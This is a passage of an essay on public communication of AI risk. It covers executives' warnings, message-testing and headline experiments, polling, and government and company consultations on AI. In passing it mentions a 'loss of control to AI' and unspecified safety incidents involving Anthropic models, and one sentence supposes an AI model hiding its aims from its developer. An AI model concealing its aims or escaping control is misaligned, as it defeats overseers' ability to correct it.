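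This comparison leaves things out. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major operator to publish its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate for its rivals. The institute's researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or did not describe real crashes. Deaths are too rare to compare precisely. The American average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been involved in only three or four. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a careful, sober driver gains less by switching than the headline figure implies. Crash rates also do not measure how many taxi drivers lose work.

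### Who gains and who pays?

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, stated Fischhoff's fifth strategy almost perfectly. He said the industry needed to explain why AI was "going to be really good for them, for their families, and for society", as Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*.

Amodei doubts that explanation will win trust. In a post from August 2026, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, he agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause. He blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He wrote that a cheerful marketing campaign would not repair this distrust, because the promise that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that "the thing that will work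 is actually curing cancer." He called failure to deliver on big promises by far the most accurate criticism of the AI industry.

He is right that a benefit people can see is more convincing than one they have to take on trust. But delivering a benefit does not fully settle Fischhoff's question of whether the deal is good for the particular people who bear the risk. A cancer drug would not replace the income of an office worker who had lost their job to an AI system, and Amodei himself has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

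Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in October, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He meant harms like hacks, scams and misuse, and he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, answered, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe" (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

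Khanna left out Altman's exception and did not dispute that the benefits might be larger than the harms. Every useful technology does some damage, and Altman was franker about it than most executives. The weak point is the phrase "the world", because the people who gain may not be the people who lose. Suppose an AI tool is worth $100 a year to each of 1,000 users, and a fraudster uses it to take $50,000 from someone else. The users together gain twice what the victim loses, but the victim is still out $50,000. If each user paid $50 into a fund, it could repay the victim in full and leave every user $50 ahead. Fischhoff wanted communicators to discuss this kind of arrangement, but Altman's quoted remarks don't mention one. Nobody can compensate people for extinction, so Khanna's point about who decides matters even more for the largest risks.

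### How blunt should a warning be?

Lehane also wanted the industry to calm down. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said, a week after a 20-year-old man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto in which the man warned that AI would make humanity extinct. Lehane criticised both the people he called doomers and those who promise everyone a life of leisure by the beach. His concern about violence is legitimate, but one attack is poor evidence of how warnings affect everyone else, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in a calmer public.

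AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) describes a different problem, which members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI raised in September. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as killer robots or as nothing much. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair and a pioneer of modern AI, wanted speakers to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He argued that shouting does not help because other people can shout just as loudly. He wanted people to discuss the uncertainty and the severity together, which is close to Fischhoff's advice on explaining numbers. He was hardly asking them to worry less, since he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

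The case for blunt warning rests on the size of the possible loss. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, responds to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If one disaster would be a thousand times worse than another, it deserves the same attention at a thousandth of the probability. This argument justifies considering a warning, but it cannot show that the warning is correct or which policy should follow. A speaker who understates a serious danger to seem reasonable also misleads people, and Fischhoff did not count that as treating them well.

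President Donald Trump began at the opposite extreme, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The later remarks are more respectful to people who are worried, but give them little idea of which guardrails Trump would accept. Fischhoff warned that a better manner backfires when an audience finds no substance behind it.

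Dismissing people's fears does harm even when the fears are exaggerated. Sandman defines risk as hazard plus outrage, where hazard is what experts measure and outrage is what makes people angry or afraid. In a passage reprinted in the essay on forever chemicals, he writes that an unresponsive risk manager "is still a tyrant, even if he or she has better data", and argues that experts who ignore outrage increase it and end up discrediting their own measurements.

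### When the people who create the risk sound the alarm

Fischhoff wrote about industries that thought their risks were small and faced a public that disagreed. The roles were partly reversed in September 2026, when the AI industry urgently warned of harm while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Fischhoff's essay has no advice for a company that says its product might kill everyone and continues to build it.

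It does suggest asking what the speaker stands to gain, but here the answer is unclear. A chemical company usually loses by admitting to a danger, which is a reason to believe the admission. An AI developer that warns of extinction may frighten the public but also impress investors. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes this case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock listings at valuations around a trillion dollars. Investors who pay that much want an extraordinarily powerful technology, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound like one.

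Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so showing that they are sincere would not refute him. He would need to show that they attract money or customers, and his own research gives some reason to doubt that they do. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to advertise AI mostly as help with everyday tasks. Anthropic is a partial exception. It ran an advertisement with a burning house and rows of tombstones, which Altman said he had taken for satire. Gioino suggests that such warnings reassure engineers, business customers and investors but put off everyone else.

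Other critics suspect a political or financial motive. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so heavily, not for safety's sake. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic gave this suspicion some support when it circulated a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed such overrides. Curi reports that one of its policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them.

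Some evidence also suggests that the warnings are not advertising. Coxon had already left Anthropic when he issued his, and Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly said that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The warnings have also antagonized some senators. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary", and John Curtis of Utah said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans.

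A company can sincerely fear a danger and still want to write the rules, so its motives do not settle whether the danger is real. Silence can be worse than a self-interested warning, as DuPont's silence about PFAS showed. If people treat every warning from a developer as advertising, developers have less reason to speak up.

People can better judge a company's warning by whether it is as open about specific, embarrassing facts. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. The company says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. That may be true,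 but a company can more easily warn about future risks in general terms than promptly admit its current problems, and such admissions are more useful to the people affected.

### What do the warnings do to the people who hear them?

Critics say extinction warnings fail to move people and distract from harms AI is already causing. Researchers have tested both claims. The best evidence for the first is a message test by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. These researchers are also campaigners who wanted to find messages that would get people to demand regulation. Their organisations include the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI.

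A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Extinction came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. According to the summary, it was the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

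This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so the losing message may still have had an effect. Someone who finds all four persuasive still has to choose a worst. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. Their focus groups suggest that the winning theme, jobs, might not lead to much political action. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason to act politically, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak result for extinction partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

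Their advice also conflicts with Fischhoff's aim of helping people judge risks accurately. They note that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are. Yet they recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", to make AI a political issue. The harms are real and this may be good campaigning, but a communicator who uses a known bias to raise concern misleads people just as much as one who uses it to reassure them.

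Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Each participant either saw no headlines or read five about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

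Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. The main sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people rated those harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

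The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes a person care less about bias or misinformation. But participants rated each risk separately and could rate all of them highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so they have to choose among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction distorts institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

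Polls from 2026 show that many Americans are uneasy about AI. An NBC News poll reported in April found that 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. In October, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with the low score for extinction in the message test, because people can worry about something when a pollster mentions it and still find other reasons to act more compelling.

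Trust is also low. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, and a Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains. In an earlier Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, from June 2025, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

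Gioino sees the 2026 figures as a sign that Amodei's warnings have backfired, while Amodei blames older distrust and undelivered promises. The polls cannot show which explanation is right, because over the same months Americans also heard about job losses, rising electricity bills and dangers to children, and many used AI themselves. To separate these causes, researchers would have to assign messages at random and then measure trust in the company that sent them. Hoes and Gilardi assigned their headlines at random but did not measure trust in AI companies, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked only which messages people found compelling.

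## Has the public been made a partner in managing AI risk?

People who understand a risk, and trust the person describing it, may still want a say in how much of it to accept. Fischhoff's last stage, partnership, gives them that say. So far, governments and AI developers have mostly asked the public for opinions and made the decisions themselves, although Australia's government, OpenAI and Anthropic each changed something after asking.

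"Participation" can mean four different things. A poll counts opinions on questions that someone else has chosen. An open consultation accepts comments from anyone, which in practice favours people who already follow the subject. For a citizens' assembly, organisers select a group, often by lot, and give it time and evidence before it makes recommendations. The public shares in the decision only if it has a vote, a veto or a promise that someone will carry out its recommendations.

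Fischhoff's reasoning suggests four tests for any of these. Did the organisers ask early, while the answers could still affect which evidence the experts collected? Whom did they ask, and did they try to reach people who had not yet taken sides? Did the answers change anything? And did anyone reply? Experts need not give way, but he wants them to make their case when they disagree, so a reasoned refusal passes the last test. Morgan and Fischhoff (2023) add a practical reason for dialogue, that nobody can know what information people need without talking to them.

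### What governments did with the comments

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how Australia, the United States and Colombia invited comments on AI. They grouped respondents by how they described themselves, then examined how each government publicised its call, what it gave people to read and what it did with the replies. They also placed each country on a standard scale of public participation, which runs from informing people to letting them decide.

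| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | National AI roadmap |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Written responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group among published responses | Individuals (36%) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
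| Official account of what changed | Linked some comments to actions | None | Said comments had "improved" the draft, but marked no changes |

Colombia did worst on timing. Its science ministry consulted academics and business leaders before the public. It released the draft roadmap two days before the public consultation and did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The final version appeared six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones.

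The American agency in charge asked the public early enough, before writing its report, but it asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused. An official later said the agency had "listened to concerns" without saying what they were. Australia made more effort, holding a town hall and eleven roundtables, with about 550 attendances in total. Its interim response explained how comments had influenced its plans, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

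Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, since they attribute its expert group partly to the submissions. But a group of experts does not include the public, and this one stopped work in September 2024.

They also object that less than 1% of each population responded, but the response rate is a poor measure of success. One per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, far too many for an agency to answer, and they might still all be enthusiasts. An agency would learn more from a few hundred people chosen to reflect the population.

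Seven of their eight recommendations aim to bring in more people. Governments should teach the public about AI, maintain comment portals, publicise consultations widely, hold regular online town halls, try methods such as policy hackathons, recruit underrepresented groups and give citizens more opportunities to comment. The other, that officials should respond to what people say, probably matters most, because better publicity will not persuade people to comment if they doubt their government will adopt their views. In a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), only 32% of people on average thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation.

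Those consultations are now two to three years old. A more recent comparison, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to August 2026. Nearly 40% had "relatively stable arrangements" for public participation and risk communication, compared with about two-thirds for setting technical standards. The threshold was low, since a country could qualify with one consultation on AI since 2024 and a complaints channel that covered AI, even if it replied to no comments and issued no public advice about risks. The assessment can identify countries that lack basic procedures, but it did not record who took part or whether policy changed, so a country that scores well may still ignore public comments.

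### Who signed the White House accord?

The public had no visible part in the best-known American agreement on AI risk. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside assessors and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

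TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists the executives who met the president, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. This aim is reasonable, but it treats the public as an audience to reassure. Neither article mentions anyone who spoke for users, workers or people living near data centres.

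Elections give the public some control. Voters elected the president who hosted the meeting, and the accord leaves room for future laws, which Congress would debate. But elections decide hundreds of issues at once and come too rarely to settle what an auditor should look for. The auditors can check whether companies keep their promises, but someone still has to judge whether the promises were the right ones. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. That left about eight weeks, slightly less time than Australia allowed for comments alone.

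### What changed when AI developers asked?

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public input into technology, asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about what they most wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the population by age, sex, income and region. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. Participants saw two statements at a time, chose the one they preferred and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the final 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, according to the project's report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023).

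Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements. The chance of this would have been about 0.3% if authorship had made no difference. This comparison slightly favours participants' statements, which were newer and had less time to collect votes, so their scores may have been more erratic. Still, the result supports Fischhoff's advice to ask people before setting the agenda. The organisers wanted to learn which risks researchers should design tests for, but participants cared more about oversight, public understanding and governance than about any particular risk. Their top concern was people relying too much on something they do not understand. Concerns about advanced AI, such as systems "taking over", ranked sixth of fifteen categories.

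The organisers wanted recommendations that OpenAI could use, so they removed statements they could not act on. Their example was that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". As a result, participants could discuss only how to develop AI safely, and the organisers did not count their views on whether to develop it.

Six participants, chosen from the first few people who had volunteered, later joined a roundtable with OpenAI. The company kept its promise to respond, though the promise did not require it to do much. In its reply, it agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation" and listed related work, much of it already under way, but did not name any decision it had changed.

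OpenAI's later exercise, on the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had a clearer result. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people and a wish for much broader input. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with an AI model's rankings of the same answers according to the Spec, which the participants did not read.

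The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If this figure refers to pairs of answers, as OpenAI's description suggests, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

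OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes and sent them to internal reviewers, who adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as unfeasible. The company published the data and explained its reasons for not adopting some changes, including risks that participants had not had to weigh, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at particular groups. This is a much better reply than the one in 2023. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it warned that changes to its more fundamental rules were less likely to succeed.

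OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has since presented such work as a safeguard, describing public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. The 2025 exercise gave participants some influence over how a chatbot answers difficult questions, but OpenAI's staff kept control. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance, so some of the wording that participants influenced may already be gone.

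Anthropic ran a similar exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company used the results to train an experimental model. The following year it added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disabled people's rights, to those it used to train Claude. The change was small, but an outsider could trace it from the public's answers to a product.

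All these exercises concerned rules for AI systems that the companies had already decided to build. No AI developer appears to have given a citizens' assembly a say in how much catastrophic risk the company may take, or in what safety evidence it must have before training a more powerful model.

### What might users know that experts do not?

Fischhoff divides knowledge about a risk into exposure (who comes into contact with the hazard, and how), toxicity (what harm it does) and mitigation (what reduces the harm). He argues that laypeople may know something special about each. For chatbots, the case is strongest for exposure, because developers can count conversations but cannot easily see what a conversation replaced or what the user did afterwards. One woman at the 2023 roundtable compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes. She feared that AI would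 likewise stop people thinking critically, and saw herself "falling into that same trap".

Users may also notice a harm before researchers have a name for it. Users' reports can be wrong, and Fischhoff warns that people exaggerate their good habits and misjudge how recently unusual things happened. Researchers should therefore treat a report as a reason to investigate. They need somewhere to collect reports, but the World Internet Conference found that only about a quarter of the countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting and sharing AI incidents.

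Users can also tell developers which precautions they misunderstand or ignore. One man at the roundtable had thought he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, and learned there that chatbots generally do not update themselves this way. A warning that assumed he already knew this would have failed. Most research on AI messages, including the chatbot-warning experiment by Zhou and colleagues, has tested material that researchers chose. The 2023 exercise is one of the few that let laypeople add to the list of concerns.

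People learn little from everyday experience about whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or hide its aims from its developer. For those risks, the case for making the public a partner depends less on any special knowledge people have than on their right to a say in how much risk they bear.

### Objections to giving the public a seat

Fischhoff's answer to sceptics who say AI is too technical for laypeople is that people with little formal education can master difficult material when they have a reason to, such as a plan to build a hazardous plant nearby. They also need only the "kernel of technical information" that bears on the decision. A member of an advisory panel could judge whether a company should wait for an outside safety test without understanding how a neural network learns.

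His argument works less well for AI, because people often want to learn when they feel they have been wronged, and most have no equivalent of the plant next door. Australia's consultation may have drawn more interest because it overlapped with an inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money back from welfare recipients. The organisers of OpenAI's roundtable called its conversations nuanced, but they had screened the six volunteers for serious interest. What people learn also depends on who teaches them. The newcomers in Kestin and Soares's study became more worried and more confident after hearing one side's leading advocate, so a fair panel would need to hear from several sides.

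Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Some evidence about AI risk could help an attacker or a rival developer, so a company cannot present it at a public meeting. But many important questions, such as how soon a company must tell people that its model has affected them, don't require dangerous details. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that developers publish overall figures on misuse and how they responded, without explaining how they catch offenders. For questions that do require confidential material, a standing advisory committee could see it on terms like those METR has accepted from Anthropic, and say publicly whether redactions had hidden anything important. However, members sworn to secrecy could not ask the people they represent what they think of that material.

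Fischhoff's example of a factory that invites its neighbours onto a committee also depends on the factory knowing who its neighbours are. More than a billion people use AI, and a catastrophe would affect everyone else too. The number of people is manageable, because a random sample of 1,000 can estimate an opinion to within about three percentage points in a city or in the whole world. OpenAI's participants were not a random sample, however, and all of them could read English. It is harder to explain why a sample's recommendations should bind billions of people who never chose it. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes choosing whom to consult according to the decision, so that residents advise on AI in their local services and bodies such as the United Nations gather views on global agreements. This works well for a city's use of AI, but a company in California can still create a worldwide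 risk before any global body has agreed on whom to ask.

Many people also suspect that organisations consult for show, and Colombia's six-day turnaround gives them good reason. Fischhoff thinks that "it pays to ask" unless an organisation means to reject every suggestion. An organisation can show that it will consider suggestions by announcing in advance which decisions are open, and publishing afterwards what it changed and why it rejected other suggestions. A standing committee is better for this than a one-off survey because its members can ask the following year what happened to their advice. They would still depend on the organisation for information, and usually for their seats.
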